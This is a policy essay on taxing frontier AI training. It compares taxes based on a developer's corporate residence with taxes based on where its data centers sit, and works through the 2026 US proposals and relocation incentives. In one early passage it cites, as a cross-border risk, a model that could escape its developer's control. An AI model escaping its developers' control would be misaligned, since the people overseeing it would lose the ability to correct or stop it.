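# Taxing Frontier AI Developers by Corporate Residence or by Data Center Location

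## What does each base tax, and how is a company's residence decided?

A tax on frontier AI training is a charge on the computing that companies use to build the most capable AI models. A state can tax the training done on computers inside its borders, whoever owns or uses them, which is a *territorial base*. Or it can tax all the training that its own companies do, wherever the computers are, which is a *residence base*. Under a territorial base, a company can avoid one country's tax by renting computers in another. A residence base is meant to remove that incentive by taxing the company's training in either place. Whether it works depends on how the state decides which companies are resident there, and on how hard it is for a company to change its residence.

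A developer trains a model by running a very large body of data through it and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C ≈ 6 × N × T, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if every parameter is used for every token. A tax can be based on the number of operations or on the money a developer spends on them. As chips improve, a dollar buys more operations, so the ratio between the two measures changes.

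The usual economic case for such a tax is that it is *corrective*, meaning that it makes a company bear the harm or risk it imposes on others. The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose a training run would earn its developer a profit of $300 million and expose everyone else to an expected harm of $500 million. The developer would go ahead without a tax, but not with a tax equal to the expected harm. A run with the same expected harm and a profit of $700 million would still happen. Nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm from a frontier model, so any tax rate would be a rough guess.

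A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that could escape its developer's control, is a risk wherever it was trained, because the finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy across borders or offer over the internet. The risk is more like carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted, than factory smoke, which falls mostly on the neighbors. If a country taxes training and the training moves abroad, the country loses the revenue but still faces the risk, which may even grow if the new host supervises developers less closely. This shift of taxed activity to places where it is untaxed is called *leakage*.

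### The two bases

A tax based on corporate residence covers a training run if the developer is resident in the taxing state, while a tax based on data center location covers it if the computers are located there.

| Developer | Where it trains | Does a territorial base cover it? | Does a residence base cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | In the taxing state | Yes | Yes |
| Resident | Abroad | No | Yes |
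| Foreign | In the taxing state | Yes | No |
| Foreign | Abroad | No | No |

A state that taxes by residence instead of data center location can tax its own developers' training abroad but not foreign developers' training inside its borders. At a tax rate t, the difference in revenue is t × (R − F), where R is what resident developers spend on training abroad and F is what foreign developers spend on training inside the state. The residence base therefore raises more revenue for a country with large developers and few foreign tenants in its data centers, and less for a country that hosts data centers for other countries' developers. Neither base covers foreign developers that train abroad, however dangerous their models, and for most countries these developers do nearly all frontier training.

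Developer D, an invented company resident in country A, spends $10 billion a year on training, with $6 billion going to computers in A and $4 billion to computers abroad. Country A taxes training spending at 10%. On a territorial base, D owes 10% of the $6 billion spent in A, or $0.6 billion. On a full residence base, it owes 10% of all $10 billion, or $1 billion. If D does its foreign training through a subsidiary, the tax yields the full $1 billion only if the law attributes the subsidiary's training to D. A foreign rival that rents $3 billion of computing in A would owe $0.3 billion on the territorial base and nothing on the residence base. D's budget is plausible for this industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments of the AI developer Anthropic at roughly $800 billion, though that is the total of its promised purchases, not its annual spending.

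Income tax lawyers use nearly the same terms with slightly different meanings. In *The Function of Corporate Tax-Residence in Territorial Systems*, Marian (2014) describes a "worldwide" or "residence-based" income tax as one in which domestic companies generally owe tax on income from everywhere and foreign companies owe tax on what they earn inside the country. Applied to training instead of income, such a system would cover three rows of the table, while a pure residence base covers two. A "territorial" income tax covers income from sources inside the country, whoever earns it, so it closely matches the territorial base.

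A territorial tax is easier to apply to training than to income because training happens on computers in a physical location. Marian's main complaint about taxing income at its source is that the source is often impossible to find. A company may do its research in one country, manufacture in another, and assign the patent to a tax-haven subsidiary that has no employees but collects the royalties. D can shift profits out of A by signing contracts, but to take training out of A's territorial base, it has to run the training on machines outside A. A residence base depends on where a company legally belongs, which can depend heavily on paperwork.

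### The tests of residence

The United States decides a company's residence by its place of incorporation. *The Rising Tax-Electivity of U.S. Corporate Residence* (Shaviro, 2011) explains that a corporation is a US resident if and only if it was created in the United States or under federal or state law. The location of its offices, staff, customers or shareholders makes no difference. The one exception concerns inversions, in which an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent.

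This rule was less arbitrary at the start than it looks now. Marian traces the explicit definition to the War Revenue Act of 1917 and the concept to a tax of 1909, and finds no explanation from Congress for either. For much of the nineteenth century, American companies did business mostly in the state that chartered them, and some states required their directors to live there. Incorporation, management, ownership and business activity tended to be in the same place, so a test based on any one of them would have given much the same answer. Today a company can have each in a different country.

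A company is resident in the United Kingdom if it is incorporated there or if the "central management and control" of its business is there, according to *INTM120030*, a page of the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority. The second test comes from court cases, which HMRC's *INTM120060* summarizes. In 1906 the House of Lords held that De Beers, a South African company with its main operations in South Africa, was resident in Britain because its controlling board exercised its powers there. The court reasoned that a company resides "where the central management and control actually abides".

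A later case, *Bullock v Unit Construction* (1959), bears more directly on AI groups. A British parent had African subsidiaries whose constitutions gave control to their own boards, which had to meet outside the UK. But those directors stood aside on everything important and the parent's board in Britain made the decisions, so the subsidiaries were UK residents. By the same reasoning, if a British developer set up a training company abroad and then decided from London which models it would train, when, and on how many chips, the new company might also be a UK resident.

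Many countries in continental Europe decide a company's residence by its place of *effective management*. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries whose model treaty most tax treaties follow, defined this in 2008 as the place where people in substance make the key management and commercial decisions for the business as a whole. Marian notes that this is usually the same place as central management and control. When Britain and a treaty partner both claim a company as resident, the treaty typically assigns it to the country of effective management, according to HMRC's *INTM154050*. If that is the other country, Britain gives up its claim, even to a company incorporated in the UK. Treaties on the OECD model cover taxes on income and capital, so a tax on training spending could fall outside them. Two countries might then both tax the same developer, with no agreed way to decide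 between them.

A state can also treat every company in a *group*, meaning a parent company and all the companies it controls, as resident in the ultimate parent's country. The group then can't avoid the tax by choosing which subsidiary does the training. But the state still needs an incorporation or management test to decide where the parent resides, and the whole group's residence depends on the result.

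### How far a company can choose

Shaviro's article is about the "electivity" of corporate residence, his term for the extent to which a company can in effect choose where it is resident. Choosing a residence for its tax advantages usually means some non-tax loss, which he compares to the exercise price of a financial option. Residence is less elective when that loss is larger.

A start-up gives up little by incorporating abroad. Shaviro opens with Microsoft, which Bill Gates founded in New Mexico in 1975, and quotes a former head of the Bermuda Stock Exchange as saying that Gates would have been far richer had he founded it in Bermuda. Founders still have reasons to prefer the United States, such as the reputation of Delaware company law, investors who favor or must hold American stock, and a place in the S&P 500 index. Once a company is American, though, leaving is hard and generally requires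 a real merger with, or sale to, someone else. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell noted the oddity that a 19-year-old who incorporates in Texas from a dorm room locks all of the company's later profits into the American tax system.

So a residence base reaches existing developers much more reliably than future ones. Even existing companies have at times found it easier to leave. Shaviro (2013) discussed a newspaper report that American companies were finding it increasingly easy to shed their residence by merging with foreign ones. In the 2011 article, he had pointed out that the United States could keep some start-ups partly because its tax on foreign income was not very heavy in practice. If it were heavier, he thought, the tax lawyers who advise founders to incorporate abroad would plausibly win far more of their arguments. That seems to me his most important point for a training tax,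 which would fall on one of a frontier developer's largest costs.

Tax writers disagree about how easily companies can manipulate an incorporation test. Marian calls it "notoriously easy to manipulate", while Bloomberg Tax's *Corporate Residence Post BEPS and Global Mobility* describes it as "difficult to manipulate" and objects to management tests as subjective and uncertain. Both can be right, because a group can create a new subsidiary in a tax haven for almost nothing, but changing the nationality of an established parent with thousands of shareholders is harder.

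Management tests have the opposite weakness. A crude way to exploit them is to fly the directors to a tax haven for board meetings. Marian thinks the British test was once vulnerable to this, because people presumed that control lay where the board met. In 2008 the OECD replaced a similar presumption in its model with a review of all the relevant facts and circumstances. HMRC's *INTM120130* says that the place of board meetings may be an important factor, but that no rule of law equates it with residence. A recent case suggests that the tactic has become risky. Cogefin was a Bermuda investment company whose directors included Bermudian lawyers. The parties disputed whether those directors or a banker living in Britain controlled it, according to Devereux Chambers' *FTT Releases Decision on Corporate Residence* (2026). Solicitor News' *Bermuda Company ruled UK tax resident* (2026) reports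 that in July 2026 a tribunal found that control lay in Britain and that Cogefin had been a UK resident from 1999 to 2017. The ruling came nine years after that period ended, which shows how slowly such a test can work.

Countries with management tests generally stop treating a company as resident if it really does move its senior managers abroad. Shaviro cites a study by the economist Johannes Voget, who found that about 6% of multinationals moved their headquarters between countries from 1997 to 2007. How hard such a move would be for an AI developer depends on whether its executives and leading researchers would go along. Many of them live around San Francisco and might not leave for a tax saving, though the $1 billion a year that D would owe on a full residence base could fund large incentives to move.

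The natural remedy is to treat a company as resident if it is either incorporated or managed in the country, so that it has to move both to escape residence. Shaviro raised this option for the United States, and Britain already does it, subject to its treaties. Marian (2013), in *Jurisdiction to Tax Corporations*, proposed instead that a company be resident where its shares trade publicly or where its central management and control is located. Shaviro had also considered a stock-listing test, but worried that it would drive companies away from American exchanges and claim some that had stronger ties to another country. He had even greater doubts about a test based on who owns the shares, because shares in a public company change hands constantly and are often held through intermediaries.

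These proposals stem from doubt about whether a company can have a real residence. Elkins, in *The Myth of Corporate Tax Residence*, argues that the concept does not apply to corporations. Marian proposes deciding first whom the tax is supposed to affect, then choosing the test that serves that purpose, rather than looking for a true residence. A corrective tax on training is supposed to affect whoever decides to train a model, so Marian's approach would favor a management test, with incorporation as a backstop against developers that move only their executives.

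### Where the main developers are resident

For most of the leading developers, the tests give the same result. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock-market listing, lists a Delaware corporation with its principal executive offices in San Francisco. The street address includes a private mailbox number, so a tax authority would need other evidence of where the directors make their decisions. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent, are also Delaware corporations, run from San Francisco and Mountain View, California, respectively. Mistral is a French company run from Paris.

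| Developer | Incorporation test | Management test | Country of the ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | United States | United States |
| OpenAI | United States | United States | United States |
| Alphabet | United States | United States | United States |
| Google DeepMind's British company | United Kingdom | United Kingdom or United States, depending on who decides | United States |
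| Mistral | France | France | France |
| Alibaba's parent company | Cayman Islands | Probably China | Cayman Islands or China, depending on the test |

Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, illustrates how these bases apply to a developer that is a subsidiary. Its British company is a UK resident by incorporation, and its parent is in California. If the British company ran a training job in an Iowa data center, a British residence base and an American territorial base would both cover the job. An American residence base that relied on incorporation alone would not cover it, because the company doing the training is foreign. If the United States instead based residence on the ultimate parent's location, both countries' residence bases would cover the job.

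Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is the hardest company to assign a residence. The cover of its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* lists the Cayman Islands as its place of incorporation. Its *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* puts the executive offices of its main operations in Hangzhou, China, and its registered office at a trust company's premises in Grand Cayman. If China used the American test of place of incorporation, it would treat the parent as foreign. But Chinese income tax law treats a foreign-incorporated company as resident when its "de facto management body" is in China. Given these addresses, that probably includes Alibaba's parent, though it depends on where its senior people actually make decisions. Training by Alibaba's Chinese subsidiaries would count as Chinese under either test. The parent's residence matters for training that the group does through companies elsewhere,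 such as in Singapore.

Marian's listing test would add the United States as a third claimant. Alibaba is run from Hangzhou, but its shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, so on a literal reading of the proposal it would be an American resident, and the United States could tax its training in China. Shaviro feared this kind of overreach from a listing test.

The tests can also leave a company with no residence anywhere. Until the Finance Act 2014 changed the rules, Ireland determined residence by central management and control, according to Irish Revenue's *Tax and Duty Manual Part 02-02-03*. The United States determined it by place of incorporation, so neither country treated an Irish-incorporated company managed in the United States as resident. Counter Tax's *Corporations Without Tax Residence* uses Apple as its case study of a group that profited from such a company. A training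 subsidiary in the same position that rented computers in a country without a training tax would fall outside both countries' residence bases unless one of them attributed its training to the parent.

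## Which base do the AI tax proposals of 2026 use?

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 are territorial, meaning they fall on data centers in the United States regardless of who owns them. The clearest exception is President Donald Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. None of the main proposals taxes training itself or sets its rate by the risk that a model imposes on other people. The proposals show what legislators find practical to tax, but they are weak evidence about how a corrective tax on training would work.

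### The proposals and their aims

The sponsors worry about different things. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, list lost jobs, environmental damage and wider harm to society and global security. They complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before anyone had settled what the tax was for. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes a further aim of spreading the wealth from the AI boom.

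Several measures mainly address the burdens data centers place on surrounding areas. In the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, Representative Andrea Salinas (2026) proposed an excise tax on the electricity that data centers use. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports a rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour for sites with more than one megawatt of capacity and expected revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which could fund things like affordable housing and public lands. A one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would owe about $88 million, a small amount compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build one.

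Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny AI data centers "bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. It would also require operators to report their electricity and water use. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, mostly by collecting the same tax sooner. Current law already denies bonus depreciation to equipment used mainly outside the United States, so the bill would remove an advantage that domestic sites now have over foreign ones.

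The Senate has also passed a non-tax measure that would have a similar effect. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which passed 62–33 in November, would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, says data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over a decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

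Other proposals are meant to help workers or the public more broadly. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax tokens at a rate tied to the unemployment rate and spend the money on public job programs. Senator Ron Wyden wants to tax data center operators and use the money largely to help people who lose their jobs to AI, as set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4825, an equity tax on AI companies, would share the industry's wealth with the public.

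| Proposal | What it would charge | Main aim | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's excise tax | Receipts of data center operators in the United States | Revenue for workers and communities | Territorial |
| Warner's bill | AI data centers, through slower deductions | Local costs and revenue | Territorial in effect |
| Salinas's bill | Electricity used by data centers | Local costs | Territorial |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Power and grid costs of large data centers | Local costs | Territorial |
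| Casar's token tax | Use of AI | Workers | Neither |
| Trump's threatened tax | Data centers that American companies build abroad | Keeping data centers in the country | Company's nationality, foreign sites only |

A territorial base suits a charge for local costs. If a data center moves from Virginia to Norway, Virginia loses the revenue, but it also loses the noise, the water use and the strain on the grid. If the training of a risky model moves abroad, Virginia loses the revenue but still faces the risk. A legislator who cares about local costs has little reason to tax data centers abroad, so the lack of rules for foreign training in these bills doesn't mean that such rules are unworkable.

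Political pressure also focused on local costs. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) cites a count of 53 data center measures on ballots in 13 states through November 2026. Voters favored limiting development in 52 of them.

Job losses depend on where companies use AI, so a tax on training does not fit them well, whether it is based on the developer's residence or the data center's location. An insurer in Ohio can replace its claims staff with a model trained in Ohio or abroad. Taxing American training may still be a good way to fund retraining for those workers, but it would not discourage the insurer from replacing them.

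### Wyden's tax on data centers

On August 6, 2026, Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a white paper proposing a gross receipts tax at a "low single-digit rate" on companies that operate data centers in the United States. A gross receipts tax applies to sales, with no deduction for costs, so even a low rate can take a large part of a company's profit. A 4% tax would equal 40% of profit for a company with a 10% margin and 200% for a company with a 2% margin.

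The operator is generally whoever runs and maintains the site and can sell its services, regardless of nationality. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies, and small in-house computing departments at businesses that don't sell AI or cloud services. Equipment from before 2024 would lower the tax for all but the largest companies. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20% reduction.

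A tax on receipts has an obvious gap when it comes to training. A developer that trains a model in its own data center sells no computing to anyone, so the data center has no receipts from the training run. A company could also sell computing cheaply to a developer that it partly owns. The staff's answer is a *deemed minimum*, an amount of receipts that the law assumes a data center has earned, given what it costs to run:

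Deemed minimum = (a share of the cost of buildings and equipment + yearly expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

Tax = rate × the larger of actual receipts and the deemed minimum

Yearly expenses include rent, wages and electricity. The white paper does not specify the share or the markup, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a developer trains in its own data center, with $2 billion of building and equipment costs assigned to the year, $1 billion of expenses and a 20% markup. The deemed minimum is $3.6 billion. At a 3% rate, the developer owes $108 million, even though it has sold nothing. For such a developer, the tax is close to a territorial tax on training spending, except that it also covers everything else the data center does.

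The deemed minimum would apply only to the biggest companies, and the staff suggest two thresholds. The first is for operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets at original cost, and it would cover every data center they own, lease or operate. The second is for customers that spend at least $2 billion a year on data center services, and it would cover any data center where one of them uses more than half of the services. A frontier developer that rents nearly all its computing could easily pass the second threshold. Its landlord would normally owe the tax, but would probably recover some of it through the rent. The staff would also apply the rules to sites that a large company does not formally own but effectively controls through loans or guarantees.

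The white paper by the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff does not settle how to treat foreign data centers that serve the American market. The staff write that the issue "merits further consideration" and that an answer should account for America's lead in advanced data centers and the other obstacles to moving. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose the plan, point out that it does not cover foreign data centers and may push investment abroad.

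The staff are much firmer about outer space, where the tax would cover any services that data centers in orbit provide to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite was a foreign asset to avoid the tax, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments to it. This rule depends on the customer's location instead of the computer's, and Congress could apply the same method to a data center in Norway. The tax would then reach an American developer that rented Norwegian computers for training. Unless the law also assumed a minimum payment, it would miss a developer that owned the Norwegian site, because there would be no payment to withhold from.

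Wyden released his promised draft legislation on October 23, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It keeps the excise tax on operators and would end several tax breaks for data centers, now including research and development credits. When he announced it, Wyden gave no rate and did not mention data centers abroad. Like the other bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. But Democrats won control of the next Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), so Wyden is in line to chair the committee that writes the Senate's tax bills.

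### Trump's threatened tax on foreign sites

At a White House press conference on November 20, 2026, Trump announced something close to the reverse of Wyden's plan. He first said the government would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then said they could, but with "a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He presented this as a way to stay ahead of China, which would otherwise "take all of them", and admitted he had not yet told administration officials.

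The only example Trump gave was a project in Finland. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that Google had announced a €13 billion investment there in September. Trump objected at the time. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), reported a post in which he was "not happy" with Google and said the company had found American permits too hard to get. So by Trump's account, Google was going abroad for easier permits, not lower taxes.

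The threatened tax depends on the company's nationality, as a residence base does, but it covers only foreign sites. Google would owe nothing on a data center in Iowa and a great deal on an identical one in Finland. Since a model trained in either place poses much the same risk, this can't be a corrective tax on that risk. The tax would also apply to building data centers for any purpose. Companies put many of them abroad to serve nearby users faster or because local law requires data to be processed there, as Bragg's colleague Ina Fried points out. A tax on foreign training alone would exempt those sites.

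Trump did not specify how the tax would work, which companies would owe it or when it would start. It is also unclear whether the tax would cover data centers that American companies only lease, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026). That could decide whether AI developers owe anything. In Queensland, Zerra DC has proposed a data center with Anthropic as its long-term main tenant. If the tax applied only to companies that build data centers, Anthropic could train there without owing it.

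The Australian government, which is trying to attract frontier AI companies, responded within two days. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said Australia still wanted the investment. He argued that American companies have good reason to keep some infrastructure outside the United States, because having it all in one country is a vulnerability. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, thought the episode showed that Australia has "a lease" on its AI supply and little control over it.

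Stan reports that the White House repeated Trump's remarks in its summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. Trump had still not explained how the government would enforce the threat when Information Age covered it on November 23.

A president can't create such a tax alone, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Bragg notes that Trump did not say whether the administration would ask Congress or rely on existing powers. The most likely existing power was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Trump had used to impose tariffs in 2025. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The act allows a president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the majority held that this does not include taxing them. A tax on building in Finland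 would be even harder to justify under the act, since a company that builds there isn't importing anything.

Congress has delegated some taxing power more clearly, but not for this purpose. Several trade laws let a president set tariffs, but only on imported goods. Section 891 of the tax code lets a president double tax rates on companies from countries that impose discriminatory taxes on Americans, but it does not apply to American companies.

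Trump may have more power to block a foreign data center than to tax it. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department refuse licenses for advanced chips, and a data center without them is of little use for training. The threat of refusal alone might change a company's plans. But refusing licenses would raise no revenue, and the power to do so would depend on American control of the chips, whatever the company's nationality.

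### Taxes on chips, tokens and revenue

Two surveys published in October 2026 cover a wider range of designs: *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur (Brookings), and *34 Ways to Tax AI*, by Ramzanali (Vanderbilt University). *34 Ways to Tax AI* groups its taxes by what they apply to: data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and the economy in general. None of the 34 is a tax on training compute. The aims in the survey's summary include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power, but not reducing the danger from the models themselves.

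The ten data center taxes, including those on electricity, property and water, are nearly all territorial. Chip taxes are harder to classify. A tariff on imported AI chips works much like a territorial tax, because it raises the cost of computing inside the country for domestic and foreign developers alike. An export fee raises the cost of computing abroad for all developers who need the chips. It could reach foreign developers that train in foreign countries, which neither a territorial nor a residence base can do. In the United States, an export fee would face a constitutional problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Many advanced chips also go straight from factories in Taiwan to buyers outside the United States.

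Taxes on revenue or tokens can be based on the location of the seller, the server or the customer. A tax on all the revenue of American AI companies would be close to a residence-based tax. Digital services taxes, which several European countries already have, instead apply to large technology companies' revenue from users in the taxing country. If a token tax worked that way, a developer could not reduce it by moving its training or its headquarters. But the tax would apply only after people started using the model. A developer could train a dangerous model, keep it for internal research and owe nothing, unless the law also taxed internal use.

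The corporate income tax already depends partly on residence, and Ramzanali includes raising it among the 34 options. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American companies, but they currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A residence-based tax on training would have to apply to spending or computing instead of profit.

In August, Patel and Gordon argued that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption but might not raise enough to help much with the national debt, according to Leddy. They prefer a broad reform of how the United States taxes capital. Their objection is serious for an AI tax meant to raise revenue, but weaker for a corrective tax on training, which can achieve its purpose even if it raises little money.

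## How does each base change a developer's reasons to move?

A corrective tax on training works only if developers respond by training less instead of moving. A developer has a reason to move its computers under a territorial base and its legal home under a residence base. How strong each reason is depends on the tax rate and the cost of the move.

### What Developer D gains by moving

Developer D, from the earlier example, spends $6 billion a year on training in country A and $4 billion abroad. A's tax rate is 10%, so D owes $0.6 billion a year on a territorial base. If the training in A would cost 4% more abroad, moving all of it would add $0.24 billion a year to D's costs but end its tax bill. D would be $0.36 billion a year better off, so it moves.

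If D spends S at home, moving saves t × S in tax and adds c × S in costs, where t is the tax rate and c is the extra cost as a share of spending. D therefore gains from moving whenever c is below t. A tax in the host country would weaken the incentive. If the host charges a rate h, D gains only if (1 + c) × (1 + h) is less than 1 + t.

Some training jobs are cheaper to move than others, so a real developer might move only part of its training. Suppose D's home training consists of three $2 billion batches that would cost 2%, 8% and 15% more abroad. A 5% tax drives out one batch and raises $0.2 billion from the two that stay. A 10% tax drives out two batches, doubling the leakage, and raises the same $0.2 billion from the one that stays.

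Under a residence base, D owes $1 billion a year wherever its computers are. If it moved its home training abroad anyway, it would pay the extra $0.24 billion and owe tax on that spending. But if D stopped being resident in A, it would owe nothing.

| What D does | Yearly tax, territorial base | Yearly tax, residence base | Extra yearly computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | $0.6 billion | $1 billion | None |
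| Moves its home training abroad | None | $1.024 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Moves only its legal residence | $0.6 billion | None | None |
| Moves both | None | None | $0.24 billion |

A saving of $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion today if it lasts forever and D discounts future money at 10% a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.10). D would weigh that against the one-off costs of leaving, such as exit taxes, legal fees and whatever it must concede in a merger with a foreign company. It would also have to guess how long the tax will last. Five years of savings are worth $3.8 billion, so if leaving costs $5 billion, D gains only if the tax would otherwise last at least about eight years. If D's training budget and the resulting saving grew by 5% a year forever, the saving would be worth $20 billion.

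Under a pure residence base, D can escape the tax by becoming a foreign company, without moving any chips. Its $6 billion of training in A would no longer be taxed, because the tax does not cover foreign developers. A developer also may not own the buildings it trains in. Anthropic will rent its new American data centers from Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. A developer with such leases could become a foreign company and keep training in the same buildings.

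### Three standards of neutrality

Tax economists have traditionally compared international tax systems by asking which business decisions each one leaves unchanged. *The Use of Neutralities in International Tax Policy* (Weisbach 2014) reviews the main standards, and the two bases rank differently depending on which standard is used.

*Capital export neutrality* requires that a country's residents face the same tax burden wherever they invest, so that they choose the location with the best return before tax. A residence base meets this standard because D pays 10% at home or abroad, so it trains wherever computing is cheapest. A territorial base leads D to spend $6.24 billion on training that it could have done for $6 billion. The extra $0.24 billion is a waste of resources, whereas the tax would only have transferred money from D to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform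 of U.S. International Taxation* describes the traditional view that taxing home and foreign investment equally is best for the world economy.

*Capital import neutrality* requires that all investments in a country face the same tax rate, whoever makes them. A territorial base meets this requirement because D and a foreign rival renting computers in A both pay 10%. Under a residence base, only D pays. If space in A's data centers is scarce, the rival can outbid D even when D would put the space to better use.

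Desai and Hines (2003), in *Evaluating International Tax Reform*, proposed a third standard, *capital ownership neutrality*, under which taxes should not affect who owns an asset. Ownership matters because some owners use an asset more productively than others. Suppose an AI laboratory in country B spends $1 billion a year on training. If D bought the laboratory and A's residence base covered that training, D would owe an extra $0.1 billion a year, worth $1 billion today if the tax lasted forever. A buyer from a country without such a tax could outbid D by up to $1 billion, even if D would run the laboratory better.

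Desai and Hines explain that their standard is met if every country exempts foreign income, or if every country taxes it and gives credit for foreign taxes. If only one state adopts a residence base, neither condition holds. Hines (2003) made a similar complaint about the American income tax in Senate testimony, saying that the United States taxed what its companies earned abroad, while other countries often did not tax their own companies' foreign earnings.

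Economists who felt they had to choose among these standards have usually favored capital export neutrality, because they think investment responds to taxes more than saving does. Weisbach rejects the choice because each standard identifies one kind of distortion without measuring it, so none of them can show whether a data center in the wrong place does more harm than one with the wrong owner. He also argues that the standards have no necessary connection to the reason for having the tax.

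The risk that justifies a corrective tax crosses borders, so ideally every dangerous training run in the world would face the same charge. That would satisfy all three standards. One state acting alone can't achieve this, so it has to accept some distortion. Which base is better depends largely on whether computers or companies are easier to move.

### How easily training can move

Training depends far less on location than *inference*, the computing that answers users' questions, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Companies put inference near users to avoid delays. If a territorial tax covered training but not inference, a developer with sites in several countries could train abroad and use its home machines for inference. It might not need to build anything new, although some users would get slower answers.

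Costs also differ only modestly between countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. Chips and other computing equipment make up roughly 70–80% of construction costs and sell for similar prices everywhere. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, but a site there was worth only 3.5% more over its life than one in the second-ranked United States, or about $350 million on a site worth $10 billion.

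The biggest differences came from how quickly a site could start operating:

| Change to an American site | Loss of value over its life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Bonus depreciation ends | $61 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that taxes matter less than speed. That is true of the taxes they modeled, but a 10% training tax would be much larger. The site in their model earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or up to $2.4 billion a year. If a developer rented all of it for training, the tax would be about $240 million a year, and three years of it would cost more than a one-year delay.

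The main obstacle to moving is that there are few places to go. In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Even in the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of just 20–30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). D could not quickly find $6 billion worth of spare computing abroad, even if it were willing to pay 4% more.

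Moving training to a new data center takes time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. For its first two years, a territorial tax would therefore fall mostly on training that could not yet move. The greater danger is that developers would build their next generation of data centers elsewhere, and a state that looked only at early revenue could easily miss this and conclude that its tax had caused no leakage.

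American developers already have several options abroad. In 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI has its Stargate project in Abu Dhabi. Google's planned investment in Finland and the proposed Anthropic site in Australia would add others. But the Gulf has become riskier. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati site would be worth 7.8% less than an American one if the war slowed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs. Brookings adds that a host government might demand access to data or use its control over the site as leverage in a dispute.

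Local opposition to data centers in the United States pushes in the other direction. Days after the midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centers (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). If local resistance delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the ten-country ranking.

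*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on computing would send investment abroad without slowing AI development worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the Emirates as likely destinations. D's arithmetic supports the claim that investment would move abroad if the tax is territorial. But ITIF doesn't estimate how much would leave at any tax rate, and it attributes the current interest in foreign sites to American officials' resistance to construction, not to taxes.

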